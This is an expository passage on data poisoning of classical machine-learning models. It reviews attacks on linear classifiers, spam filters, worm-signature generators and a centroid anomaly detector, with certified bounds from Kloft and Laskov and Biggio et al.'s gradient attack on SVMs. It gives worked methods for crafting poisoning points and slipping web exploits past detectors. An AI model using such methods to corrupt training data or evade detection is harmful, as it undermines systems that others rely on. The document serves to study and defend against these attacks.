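# Data poisoning by inserted training points: attacks on linear learners and certified bounds on the damage

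## How an inserted training point moves a decision boundary

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model makes errors that suit the attacker. Often the attacker can only add examples and has no access to the stored data, the training program or the finished model. Adding examples takes only an account on a review site, or a few emails to a company whose spam filter retrains every week.

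Researchers have studied this restricted attack most closely on simple models, especially linear classifiers, because they can often work out the effect of an added example on paper. They want to know how inaccurate a model can become when an attacker may add a given number of examples, and whether a defender can prove an upper bound on the error.

### Linear classifiers and their training data

A classifier learns from examples, each of which has a list of numbers x, called its features, and a label y that names its class. For a spam filter, the features might record which words an email contains, and the label would be "spam" or "legitimate". With two classes, the labels are usually written as +1 and −1. Training searches for model parameters that fit the examples. Whether the model is also right about new examples depends on their having the same distribution as the training examples,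 which *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) calls the stationarity assumption. An attacker who supplies part of the training set breaks that assumption.

A linear classifier computes a score for each example,

score(x) = ⟨θ, x⟩ + b,

where θ is a list of weights, ⟨θ, x⟩ is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. A positive score means class +1 and a negative score means class −1. The places where the score is exactly zero form the decision boundary. With one feature the boundary is a single number, with two it is a straight line, and with more it is a flat surface. Poisoning a linear classifier therefore comes down to shifting that surface, tilting it, or swapping its two sides.

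### A classifier that cuts halfway between two means

One simple linear classifier computes the mean of each class and puts the boundary halfway between the two means. Suppose there is a single feature, with ten negative examples at −1 and ten positive examples at +1. The boundary is at 0, and the classifier gets all twenty right.

Now an attacker inserts one point at 21 and labels it negative. The eleven negative examples add up to −10 + 21 = 11, so their mean is +1, the same as the positive mean, and there is no longer a threshold between the two means. If the attacker places the point slightly beyond 21, the negative mean moves to the right of the positive one, and the classifier puts all twenty clean points in the positive class.

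An obvious defence is to discard outliers before training. Suppose the defender removes any example with a negative label that lies more than 2 away from the clean negative mean of −1. This removes the point at 21, and the most damaging position left to the attacker is +1. Two points inserted there bring the sum of the negative examples to −8 over twelve points. Their mean is about −0.67, and the boundary moves to about 0.17. All twenty clean points are still on the correct side, and only new examples between 0 and 0.17 would be classified differently.

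If a class has m clean points and the attacker inserts k points at a distance r from its mean, the mean moves by k·r/(m + k) and the boundary by half of that. The shift is proportional to r, while the fraction k/(m + k) always stays below 1. An attacker who can choose any r can therefore move the boundary any distance with one point, so a defender gains little by limiting only the number of points. Capping r keeps the shift below r/2, however many points are inserted. With r = 2, the boundary in the example can never reach +1, and moving it to 0.5 takes ten inserted points, as many as there are clean negatives.

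The filter in this example used the mean of the clean data, which a real defender does not know because the clean and poisoned points arrive mixed together. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, analysed a filter that has to use the mixed data. It accepts any point inside a ball of fixed radius, centred on the mean of all the points accepted so far. The attacker places a point on the edge of the ball, on the side facing the goal. When the filter retrains, the ball moves slightly towards the goal, so the next point can lie further out. If the ball is initially centred on the mean of N clean points, the attacker must insert at least N(e^D − 1) points to move the centre by D radii.

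In the two-means example, with N = 10 and a radius of 2, moving the negative mean from −1 to +1 shifts it by one radius. The formula gives at least 18 points, and adding up the steps one point at a time gives 19. With the fixed filter, no number of points could move the mean that far. Still, the number of points needed grows exponentially with the distance, so an attacker makes slow progress against this kind of filter. The analysis also leaves out any clean data arriving during the attack, which would slow the drift further.

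### Hinge loss and the support vector machine

Most of the research concerns a better linear classifier, the support vector machine (SVM). It measures its errors on training examples with the hinge loss:

max(0, 1 − y·score(x)).

A positive example with a score of 2 has zero loss. At a score of 0.4, the example is still on the correct side, but only just, and the loss is 0.6. The loss is 2 at a score of −1 and 21 at a score of −20. As the score falls below 1, the loss grows linearly without limit.

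Training an SVM means choosing θ and b to minimise ½‖θ‖² plus a constant C times the total hinge loss. The margin is the strip where the score lies between −1 and +1, and smaller weights make it wider. Minimising the first term therefore favours a wide margin, while C sets the penalty for examples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of it.

In a trained SVM, each training example i has a weight αᵢ between 0 and C, and θ is the sum of αᵢyᵢxᵢ over all examples. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, sort the examples by this weight. Those outside the margin on their correct side are "reserve points" with weight zero, and deleting one leaves the boundary unchanged. Examples exactly on the edge of the margin generally have a weight between 0 and C, and those inside the margin or on the wrong side have the full weight C. Only the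 examples with non-zero weight, called support vectors, determine the boundary, so inserting a point that the trained SVM already places outside the margin on its correct side has no effect.

The cap on αᵢ limits each example's weight to C, but it doesn't protect the SVM, because each example contributes its weight times its features to θ, and the attacker can make the features as large as they like. In the earlier example, with C = 1, the SVM trained on the clean data has score x, a boundary at 0 and zero total hinge loss. After the attacker inserts the negative point at 21, the old model has a hinge loss of 22, all from that point. A model with θ = 0 and b = −1 scores every input −1. Its hinge loss is 2 on each of the ten positive examples and zero on the rest, for a total of 20. No model has a lower training objective, so training produces this one, which classifies every input as negative.

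A point at 18 would have left the boundary at 0, and so would two points at +1. In this example, the SVM's boundary stays fixed under attacks that move the two-means classifier's boundary, and then the SVM fails abruptly. The failure is abrupt partly because the data are artificial, with all the clean examples in two places. Biggio and colleagues show that an SVM's solution generally changes smoothly as an attack point moves, as long as no example changes its category. They also found that, with a linear SVM, the validation error they were maximising has no upper limit as the attack point moves outwards, so they had to confine the point to a region around the training data.

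### What the attacker can do and know

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe poisoning as a game between an attacker and a defender. First, n clean examples come from the true distribution. The attacker sees them and adds εn examples, choosing both features and labels. The defender then trains on the combined set, with or without a filter, and the defender's loss is the resulting model's loss on fresh data. Here ε is the number of inserted points divided by the number of clean ones, so in the example above, one point added to twenty clean ones gives ε = 5%.

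In this setting, the attacker can add training points but cannot edit or delete clean examples. Steinhardt and colleagues justify the restriction by arguing that systems constantly collect new data, such as reviews and insurance claims, whereas altering stored data would first require breaking into the system. Biggio and colleagues make the same argument about malware detection, where training examples often come from public repositories and honeypots. Honeypots are decoy machines set up to attract attacks, so anyone can send data to them.

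The game is much more generous about what the attacker knows, which includes the learning algorithm, the filter and every clean example. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, published by Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Biggio and colleagues concede that knowing the exact training set is generally unrealistic, though an attacker could collect a substitute set from the same distribution. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) later distinguished three levels of attacker knowledge: the training data alone, the training data plus the model and training procedure, and all of these plus the test data.

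A proved limit on the damage an all-knowing attacker can do also holds for an attacker who knows less, so a defender can safely assume full knowledge, though the limit may be looser than necessary. But an experimental attack that assumes full knowledge shows what a very well-informed attacker could do, and a real one may do less damage.

The free choice of labels is also a strong assumption, since the attacker may have no say in the labels when people label the training data by hand. But Newsome, Karp and Song showed in *Paragraph* (2006) that an attacker can obstruct learning even when every label is correct, by choosing which misleading features the examples contain.

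Comparing budgets across papers requires care, because some divide the number of inserted points by the size of the clean set and others by the size of the enlarged set. If 101 emails are added to a set of 10,000, they equal 1.01% of the clean set and 1% of the enlarged one, a negligible difference. But when ε is 30% of the clean set, the inserted points make up only 23% of the training data. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual limit in the literature at under 30% of the data. Other work sets the budget as a count. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), for example, the attacker may alter up to a fixed number of samples.

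### Other ways to poison, and other aims

An attacker can also corrupt a training set without inserting points. *Exact Certification* covers attackers who make bounded changes to only the features of existing examples (a "clean-label" attack) or only the labels (a label flip), and attackers who replace whole examples with arbitrary ones. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes a typical label-flip attack as one in which the attacker changes some share of the labels but cannot change the features.

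Flipping a label is a much weaker attack than inserting a point freely, because the flipped example stays where the clean example was. In the two-means example, flipping one positive example to negative moves the boundary to about 0.09, the same distance as inserting one negative point at +1, and the attacker cannot place the flipped example at 21. A limit on the damage from label flips therefore does not apply to insertions.

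Attackers also differ in their goals. An indiscriminate attack is meant to raise the error on test data as a whole. Steinhardt and colleagues compare it to a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service useless to everyone. A targeted attack is meant to change the model's answer on particular inputs, such as one company's emails or one photograph. Koh and colleagues note that targeted attacks need less control over the training set, since most of the model can stay the same. They find indiscriminate attacks more interesting statistically, because an attacker who controls 1% of the data and wants 10% more errors has to change the model substantially.

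An indiscriminate attack is also easier to notice. The survey *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) observes that users would catch most such attacks when validating a model that someone else has trained. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) covers both targeted poisoning and backdoor attacks. A backdoor attack uses the training data to teach the model to associate a trigger, such as a small patch on an image, with a wrong answer. The attacker then adds the trigger to inputs at test time.

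### Spam filters, worms and network traffic before 2010

Kearns and Li had proved by 1993 that enough malicious examples defeat any learner, but the practical attacks appeared in computer security more than a decade later. Two attacks from 2006 targeted Polygraph, a program that generated signatures for computer worms from byte strings common to suspicious network traffic. Polygraph's designers reported that it could cope with 80% noise. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues defeated it with 50% by designing noise to resemble the worm in everything except the parts that mattered. Newsome and colleagues left the labels correct and put irrelevant strings into the worm samples. Polygraph's signatures then required those strings, so later copies of the worm could evade detection by leaving them out. They calculated that a worm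 Polygraph would have stopped after infecting 0.5% of vulnerable machines could reach 33%.

Barreno and colleagues introduced a classification of attacks along three axes in the same year and extended it in 2010. A causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for inputs that the trained model gets wrong. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the model, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. The third axis runs from targeted to indiscriminate. In these terms, inserting points to wreck a classifier's overall accuracy is a causative, indiscriminate availability attack.

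The same group then carried out such an attack on SpamBayes, a widely used spam filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues sent it emails containing an entire English dictionary. Training the filter on these emails, correctly labelled as spam, turned ordinary words into signs of spam. Adding 101 of them to 10,000 other emails made the filter no longer worth using. Barreno and colleagues reported a smaller test in 2010, with about 1,000 messages and 1% contamination, in which the share of legitimate email that the filter recognised fell from about 97% to 66%. A word list drawn from online discussion groups reduced it to 47%.

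These messages were extreme, although they made up only 1% of the total. Nelson and colleagues point out that when dictionary emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained seven times as many words as the whole original data set. The attacker had inserted few points but placed them very far out, like the single point at 21. Points that extreme are also easy to catch. A defence that measured how much each new message harmed the filter's accuracy, and rejected the harmful ones, removed every dictionary email. It did much worse against emails aimed at a single message. When the attacker knew all the words in the target message, the filter still marked it as spam 66% of the time, compared with 86% without the defence.

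Anomaly detectors, which learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alarm at anything else, can be vulnerable to slower attacks. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested a detector that monitored traffic on Abilene, an American research network. On clean data, it missed 4% of denial-of-service attacks. After a week in which the attacker added an average of 10% more traffic to the links along one route, it missed 24%. In a more gradual version, called "Boiling Frog", the attacker raised the volume by only 5% from one week to the next and after three weeks had a 50% chance of going undetected.

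## Kloft and Laskov (2010): dragging an anomaly detector towards an attack

The Abilene experiments measured how much gradual poisoning weakened one detector on one network, but not how far a more patient attacker could have gone. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, answered that question for a simpler detector. Several intrusion-detection systems already used this detector because it needs little computation. Kloft and Laskov (2012) is a revised version of the paper under the same title.

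Kloft and Laskov proved that an attacker who supplies all of the detector's new data can move it any distance. If the attacker supplies only a fixed share of the data, the detector stops moving, on average, at a distance that depends on that share. For 20 real attacks on web servers, they calculated that the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic.

### The detector and the attack

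The detector is the same moving ball that Barreno and colleagues analysed as a filter. With c for the mean of the stored points, it accepts a new point x if

‖x − c‖ ≤ r,

and raises an alarm otherwise. In the web-server study, each point represents a request to the server, and an alarm means that the request may be an attempt to break in.

Normal traffic changes over time, so the detector updates the mean after every point it accepts, while r stays fixed.

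The attacker has an exploit, an input that takes over a vulnerable program. The exploit's point, A, lies outside the ball. The attacker first sends requests that drag the ball towards A, and the exploit gets through once the ball covers A.

Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker can only add points and always knows the current mean. They consider the second assumption realistic for network traffic, because anyone who can monitor the connection to the server sees roughly the same requests as the detector and can compute roughly the same mean.

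To measure the attacker's progress, let c₀ be the starting mean and a the direction from c₀ to A, as a vector of length 1. The displacement is

D = ⟨c − c₀, a⟩ / r,

the distance the mean has moved towards A, in radii. If A lies 1.18 radii from c₀, the attacker needs D = 0.18.

### Why the best attack point lies on the edge

Any point the detector accepts can be written as c + b, where the length of b is at most r. If the new point has weight w in the updated mean, the mean moves by w·b, and its progress towards A is w⟨b, a⟩. Because a has length 1, ⟨b, a⟩ is at most the length of b, and so at most r. It equals r only when b = r·a. The best attack point is therefore

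c + r·a,

on the edge of the ball, in the direction of the target. It increases D by exactly w.

This shows that the point is the best choice for a single step. If the weights are fixed in advance, the largest possible step is the same wherever the mean is, so an attacker cannot gain by taking a worse step now in order to take a better one later. Repeating the best single step is therefore the best attack overall.

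### A detector that keeps every point

Suppose the detector starts with n clean points, never forgets anything, and receives only attack points from then on. The first attack point has weight 1/(n + 1), the next has 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points,

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The inequality holds because each term 1/(n + k) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n + k − 1 and n + k. Solving for i gives

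i ≥ n(e^D − 1),

which is the exponential cost that Barreno and colleagues had reported for their filter. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph also published the result in 2006, following Nelson's master's thesis of the year before, and Kloft and Laskov gave an alternative proof.

The earlier analysis also covered a detector that retrains only occasionally. In the version that Barreno and colleagues describe, the detector has no clean data at all, and the attacker adds a batch of points before each of T retrainings. If the total number of points grows from M to M′ in one batch, the mean moves by 1 − M/M′ radii. After the first batch, then, no batch can move it a full radius, however large it is. Moving the mean by D radii takes at least

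((T − 1)/(T − D))^(T − 1)

points. For D = 3, that is 27 points with four retrainings and about 10 with ten. With more and more retrainings the requirement falls towards e², or about 7.4. An attacker in a hurry has to send more data, so a defender gains something by retraining less often.

### A detector with a fixed window

A detector that keeps every point adapts more and more slowly to real changes in traffic, because each new point has less effect than the one before. Detectors therefore often keep a window of n points and remove one whenever they add one. Kloft and Laskov considered four rules for choosing what to remove: the oldest point, a random point, the point nearest to the new one, or a copy of the current mean.

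The last of these, which they call "average-out", is the easiest to analyse. The update is

c′ = c + (x − c)/n,

so every new point has weight 1/n, and after i attack points D = i/n. The number of points needed is now only proportional to the distance. Removing a random point gives the same displacement on average, because the average of the stored points is the mean.

Kloft and Laskov treat removing the oldest point as essentially equivalent to average-out. Displacement still grows linearly in the long run, but working through the updates shows that the attack is faster. At first, the points leaving the window are clean ones from around the starting position, so each replacement moves the mean by about (1 + D)/n radii rather than 1/n, where D is the displacement so far in radii. In a large window, D reaches about 1.7 by the time the attacker has replaced every clean point, compared with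 1 under average-out. After that, the mean settles into moving about two radii per window of attack points.

With 1,000 points at the start, the attacker's costs compare as follows.

| Displacement D | Attack points if the detector keeps everything | Attack points under average-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | at least 198 | 180 |
| 1 | at least 1,719 | 1,000 |
| 3 | at least 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | at least 147,414 | 5,000 |

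The difference is large only for distant targets. None of the exploits in the web-server study needed a displacement above 0.18, and at that distance the attacker would have needed only about a tenth more points if the detector had kept every point. The exponential bound therefore protects a detector well only if real attacks look very different from normal data.

A larger window also slows the attack, and Kloft and Laskov suggest using one as a compromise. Doubling the window size n doubles the number of points the attacker must send, but makes the detector slower to adapt to legitimate changes.

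### Removing the nearest point

Removing the stored point nearest to the new one seems safer, because an attack point near the edge of the ball will tend to replace another point near the edge, perhaps an earlier attack point, rather than a clean point in the middle. The mean then moves only slightly.

To attack this rule, the attacker divides the space into Voronoi cells, one for each stored point. A cell contains every location closer to its own stored point than to any other. A new point x that lands in the cell of a stored point z replaces z and moves the mean by (x − z)/n. For each cell, the attacker finds the location inside both the cell and the ball that is furthest from z in the direction of the target. This is usually a corner of the cell. The attacker then inserts the best candidate from all n cells. Standard optimisation software can carry out each search, since all but one of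 the constraints are linear.

Once a cell is completely outside the moving ball, the attacker can no longer replace its stored point, which stays in the window and holds the mean back. The attacker therefore does better to replace the point before this happens, even when another replacement would give more immediate progress.

These interactions made it too hard to find the best sequence of attack points. Kloft and Laskov instead chose the best point at each step and measured the result in simulations, so a cleverer attacker might do better. They drew 100 clean points from a Gaussian distribution in 2 to 100 dimensions, inserted 500 attack points, and averaged over 10 runs. The displacement grew linearly in every case. In low dimensions it was comparable to that of a detector that keeps everything, but in high dimensions it grew faster than under average-out.

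A rough geometric argument explains most of this. If the Voronoi cells were n equal balls packed tightly into the detector's ball, each would have a radius of about n^(−1/d) times the detector's, because volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius. With 100 points, this ratio is 0.1 in two dimensions, 0.63 in ten and about 0.95 in a hundred. In high dimensions, an attack point can therefore lie almost the detector's full radius from the point it replaces, even though that point is its nearest neighbour. The argument does not explain why the attack overtook average-out, since the ratio of the radii never exceeds 1.

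Kloft and Laskov proved that there is always a best attack point that combines only the stored points and the attack direction, so dimensions beyond about n, the number of stored points, do not help the attacker.

### An attacker who controls part of the traffic

So far, every new point has come from the attacker. A working server also receives ordinary requests, and these pull the mean back. Kloft and Laskov model this by assuming that each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν. The count i now includes clean points, and the detector uses average-out.

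When the mean has moved D radii, an attack point on the edge adds 1/n to D. Clean points lie on average at the starting mean, so a clean point subtracts D/n on average. The expected change in D is

(ν − (1 − ν)D)/n.

This is positive at first and falls to zero when D = ν/(1 − ν), where the attacker's push and the pull of the clean data balance. The expected displacement after i arrivals is

E(D) = (1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i) · ν/(1 − ν),

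which approaches ν/(1 − ν) and never exceeds it. With 5% of the traffic, the attacker can move the mean by 0.053 radii on average. With 20% the limit is 0.25 radii, and with half the traffic it is 1. Continuing the attack for longer doesn't raise the limit.

The ratio ν/(1 − ν) is the number of attack points per clean point, which Steinhardt and colleagues call ε, so the expected displacement cannot exceed ε radii. If the ball always stayed around the clean mean, the limit would be ν radii. Letting the ball move raises the limit only from 0.05 to 0.053 radii at ν = 5%, but from 0.9 to 9 radii at ν = 90%.

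Turned around, the formula gives the smallest share with which the attacker can reach a displacement of D on average:

ν ≥ D/(1 + D).

Kearns and Li's limit for every learner contains the same ratio, with the tolerated error rate in place of D.

The proof assumes that clean points are independent draws from a single distribution, whose mean is the starting mean, and that they all lie within r of that mean. It also assumes that the attacker's share stays at ν, and that the detector accepts every clean point, even one that the moving ball no longer covers. Kloft and Laskov call this last assumption "rather artificial" and drop it in a second version of the bound.

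Kloft and Laskov still assume that the clean distribution never changes, although the detector has a fixed window because normal traffic does change. The attacker would need a smaller share than the formula gives if legitimate traffic drifted towards the exploit, and a larger one if it drifted away.

The limit also applies to the average displacement, whereas the attacker needs the ball to cover the exploit only once. Kloft and Laskov proved that the variance goes to zero as the window and the number of arrivals grow, but it can matter in a window of ordinary size. With n = 1,000 and ν = 0.14, the limit on the average is 0.163 radii, and late in the attack their variance bound allows a standard deviation of about 0.026 radii. The actual fluctuations may be much smaller, but the result does not rule out an attack that by chance goes somewhat beyond the limit.

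With a very large window, the fluctuations hardly matter. In a simulation with n = 100,000, ν = 0.05 and 500,000 arrivals, the displacement closely followed the formula.

### Stopping the updates when false alarms rise

As the ball moves towards the target, some normal requests fall outside it on the opposite side. The detector rejects these requests and doesn't learn from them, so they no longer pull the mean back. The attacker's points then make up a larger share of the accepted data, and the ball moves faster.

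These rejected requests are false alarms, so a defender can watch for them. In the second version of the model, the detector accepts clean points only if they fall inside the current ball. If the false-alarm rate rises above a threshold α, the detector returns to its starting position and stops updating for a while.

The bound follows from the same balance as before, with two corrections. The rejected points, at most a share α of the clean ones, no longer pull the mean back. Those that remain may also lie slightly towards the target on average, because the rejected ones are mostly on the far side, and this adds at most α. The expected change in D is then at most

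(ν + α(1 − ν) − (1 − ν)(1 − α)D)/n,

which is zero when

D = (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

Kloft and Laskov proved that the expected displacement never exceeds this bound. When α = 0, the bound reduces to ν/(1 − ν). When α = 0.005, the bound for an attacker with 5% of the traffic rises from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

The proof no longer assumes that the detector accepts every clean point, but it does assume that the clean data is symmetric around the starting mean, so that returning to the start does not itself help the attacker. The defender must also measure the false-alarm rate, which requires knowing which rejected requests were harmless. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough for a reliable estimate.

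Kloft and Laskov chose a threshold by running attacks that made up different shares of the traffic and measuring the false-alarm rate on 500 requests known to be clean. A very low threshold would switch off learning almost permanently, while a high one would let an attack continue unnoticed. They settled on α = 0.005, compared with a false-alarm rate of 0.001 before the attack. On 500 requests, a rate of 0.005 is only two or three false alarms, so a defender would need a much larger sample to notice the change reliably.

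### Tests on web-server traffic

For the main experiments, Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 requests to a web server at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST in Germany over ten days, and drew 2,950 of them at random as normal data. For the malicious data, they used Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer security, to generate 69 attack instances in 20 classes, one class per exploit. They edited the attacks to resemble the normal requests in everything but the malicious content.

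The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained, scaled so that long requests did not count for more than short ones. Almost 17 million (256³) such sequences are possible, but about 250 dimensions captured 99% of the variation among 1,000 requests. Without poisoning, the detector scored 0.987 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy that covers only false-alarm rates below 1%.

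An attacker has to send actual requests, and most points in this space do not correspond to any string of bytes. Finding the string closest to a given point is computationally intractable in general. Kloft and Laskov got round this by joining pieces of normal requests in roughly the right proportions. They hid the result in the body of a type of request that does not need one, because the server ignores that body. But this makes the requests long and easier to notice.

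They first gave the attacker full control of the new data, using a window of 250 points and the nearest-point rule. All 20 exploits eventually got past the detector. The attacker had to replace between 5 and 88 points (2% to 35% of the window). The mean moved linearly, at about half the speed expected under average-out. They attributed this to the approximations needed to build real requests.

They then calculated the share of traffic an attacker would need for each exploit. Using 1,000 normal requests, they set the radius to give a false-alarm rate of 0.001, measured how far each exploit lay outside the ball, and put that distance into D/(1 + D). The results for eight of the exploits were:

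| Exploit | Displacement needed, in radii | Critical share of traffic ν |
|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 0.058 | 5.5% |
| AWStats ConfigDir execution | 0.067 | 6.3% |
| Barracuda image execution | 0.073 | 6.8% |
| PHP Include | 0.097 | 8.8% |
| Pajax Execute | 0.107 | 9.7% |
| IIS Unicode attack | 0.153 | 13.3% |
| Apache chunked encoding | 0.176 | 15.0% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% |

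Five exploits needed less than 10% of the traffic, and the other fifteen needed between 13.2% and 15.2%.

These are calculated values. Kloft and Laskov tested the one for the IIS 5.0 WebDAV exploit, the furthest from the normal data, by simulating the attack against an average-out detector. The exploit requires a displacement of about 0.18 radii, so the critical share is 0.18/1.18, or about 0.152. The attack failed with ν = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.14, and succeeded with ν = 0.16. On average, the mean can move at most 0.14/0.86 = 0.163 radii with ν = 0.14 and 0.16/0.84 = 0.190 radii with ν = 0.16.

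The calculation ignores the effect of false alarms. Using the bound for α = 0.005 instead lowers the critical share from 0.152 to 0.148. Both values lie between 0.14 and 0.16, so the simulation cannot show which is more accurate.

Clean traffic slows even a successful attack. At ν = 0.16, the expected displacement given by the formula reaches 0.18 after about 3.5 windows of traffic. With a window of 1,000 points, that is about 3,450 requests, including about 550 from the attacker. An attacker who controlled all the traffic would need 180 requests.

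Kloft and Laskov argue that controlling this much traffic could be prohibitively expensive on a busy site. The server they recorded received only about 14,500 requests a day, so an attacker would have had to add between about 840 and 2,600 requests a day to reach the critical shares in the table. One computer can easily send that many. On a small site, the limit on the attacker's share therefore protects the detector only if the defender enforces it, for example by limiting how many requests from each sender the detector learns from.

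### Changes in the 2012 version

The 2012 version keeps the same bounds and table of critical shares. It adds a simulation of the ALT-N WebAdmin exploit, the exploit closest to the normal data. The predicted critical share is 0.055, and the attack succeeded at ν = 0.06 and failed at 0.045. The predictions now matched the simulated outcomes for both the nearest and the furthest exploit.

The revision also makes clear that the detector starts from purely clean data and that the radius never changes, since an attacker might otherwise poison the radius too. For the false-alarm bound, it requires the clean data to be symmetric only along the direction of the attack. One sentence reverses an inequality, so the attack appears to fail when the target is closer than the limit. According to the theorem, the attack fails, on average, when it needs a displacement greater than ν/(1 − ν). Kloft and Laskov's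 *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010), a shorter conference paper, contains the main results but omits the false-alarm bound for lack of space.

The largest addition is a section on kernels. A kernel is a function that lets a learner work in a transformed feature space without computing coordinates there. A simple ball in that space can correspond to a complicated region of the original data, which makes the detector much more flexible. The proofs still hold in the transformed space because they use only distances and inner products.

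The attack itself is harder to carry over, because the best point in feature space may not correspond to any real input. Biggio and colleagues objected in 2012 that an attacker has to construct actual data and has no practical access to the feature space. Kloft and Laskov accept that their analysis overestimates the attacker here, but consider this acceptable in a security analysis, where underestimating the attacker would be worse. The objection therefore counts against using their method as a practical attack, but does not affect the upper bounds.

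The false-alarm bound relies on a symmetry assumption that some common kernels can break. Kloft and Laskov reply that the bounds were accurate in their experiments. But they ran the poisoning experiments with a linear kernel, which leaves the input space unchanged, so they did not test the cases where the assumption is most likely to fail.

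## Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012): one crafted point against a support vector machine

Kloft and Laskov could give a formula for the best attack point because a new point shifts their detector's mean by a known amount. An SVM has no such formula because its boundary comes from an optimisation over all the training examples, so one new point can change the weights of many others. Biggio and colleagues calculated how a trained SVM changes when an attacker moves one inserted point slightly, and used this to move the point towards a damaging position. In their best-known experiment, adding one such point to 100 images of handwritten digits raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

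The paper won the International Conference on Machine Learning's 2022 Test of Time Award. According to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022), the committee considered it one of the earliest and most impactful papers on poisoning. Unlike Kloft and Laskov's bounds, its results show only what an attacker can achieve, and a better attack might do more damage.

### The attacker's problem

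The attacker first chooses a label y_c for the inserted point and then looks for the most damaging features x_c. To measure the damage, the attacker draws a separate validation set from the same distribution as the clean data and maximises the SVM's total hinge loss on it:

L(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ·score(xₖ)).

The scores come from an SVM trained on the clean data plus the attack point. The hinge loss replaces the number of errors, which changes only in jumps and so can't be used to determine which way to move the point.

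Evaluating each candidate position requires training a new SVM, so one optimisation contains another. Mei and Zhu later studied this bilevel form in general. L can have many peaks, and Biggio and colleagues settled for gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the point a short way in the direction that increases L fastest. It can stop at a peak lower than the highest one.

### How the SVM responds to a small move

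A trained SVM satisfies the KKT conditions, the equations and inequalities that hold at the optimum of a constrained problem. Each training point is a reserve point (αᵢ = 0), an error point (αᵢ = C) or a margin point, whose weight generally lies between 0 and C. Every margin point satisfies yᵢ·score(xᵢ) = 1, and the weights satisfy Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0.

The score of any example x is

score(x) = Σⱼ αⱼyⱼK(xⱼ, x) + b,

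where K is the kernel. For a linear SVM, K(xⱼ, x) is simply ⟨xⱼ, x⟩.

Suppose the attack point is an error point and moves a very short distance. If every training point stays in its set, the reserve points keep weight 0 and the error points keep weight C. Only b and the weights of the margin points can change, and they must change in a way that keeps every margin point on the edge. Writing d for a small change, this gives one equation for each margin point i:

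Σⱼ yⱼK(xⱼ, xᵢ)·dαⱼ + db + α_c·y_c·dK(x_c, xᵢ) = 0.

The sum runs over the margin points, and α_c is the attack point's weight. The requirement that Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0 adds one more equation, Σⱼ yⱼ·dαⱼ = 0.

With s margin points, there are s + 1 linear equations and s + 1 unknowns, namely the s changes in weight and the change in b. After solving them, the attacker can calculate how much each validation example's score changes. The change in the validation loss is then

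dL = −Σₖ yₖ·d score(xₖ),

where the sum covers only the validation examples with non-zero hinge loss. Repeating the calculation for each feature of x_c gives the gradient. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, calls this technique implicit differentiation. The attacker differentiates the conditions that the solution must satisfy, without needing a formula for the solution itself.

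The paper contains two misprints that affect anyone implementing the attack. The printed gradient lacks a minus sign, so it points in the direction that decreases the loss. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) include the sign in a similar derivation in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*. The conference proceedings version of Biggio and colleagues' paper also omits a factor when inverting the matrix of the linear system.

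### A worked example

For a linear SVM, the equations imply that when the attack point moves, θ changes by α_c·y_c times the part of the move that is perpendicular to every line joining two margin points.

Take the ten negative examples at −1 and the ten positive ones at +1 from the earlier example, and add a second feature that is 0 for all of them. An attacker copies a positive example at (1, 0), labels it negative and moves it up to (1, h). With C = 1, training gives

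score(x) = x₁ − h·x₂.

All twenty clean examples are still on the edge of the margin, but the boundary has tilted, by 45 degrees at h = 1. A new positive example at (1, 1) has a score of 1 − h, so the SVM misclassifies it when h > 1.

When h reaches √2 (about 1.41), the attack point reaches the edge of the margin and becomes a margin point. Its weight then falls as it moves further up, and the score becomes x₁ − (2/h)·x₂. The gradient at h = 1.4 still points upwards, but jumping to h = 3 would reduce the size of the weight on x₂ from 1.4 to 0.67. The gradient is therefore reliable only for steps small enough to leave the three sets unchanged.

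The attacker could tilt the boundary because the clean data contained no information about the second feature. The digit experiments give the attacker similar freedom in many dimensions. Each image has 784 pixels, but 100 training images can supply at most 99 independent differences between margin points, so moves in at least 685 dimensions can change θ, although many of these dimensions are pixels that are blank in nearly every image.

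### Reserve points, kernels and the box

Every term in the gradient is multiplied by the attack point's weight α_c. If the point becomes a reserve point, its weight and the gradient are both zero, so the search stops even if a much more damaging position lies a little further on. Biggio and colleagues therefore recommend starting well away from the region where the SVM would classify the point correctly.

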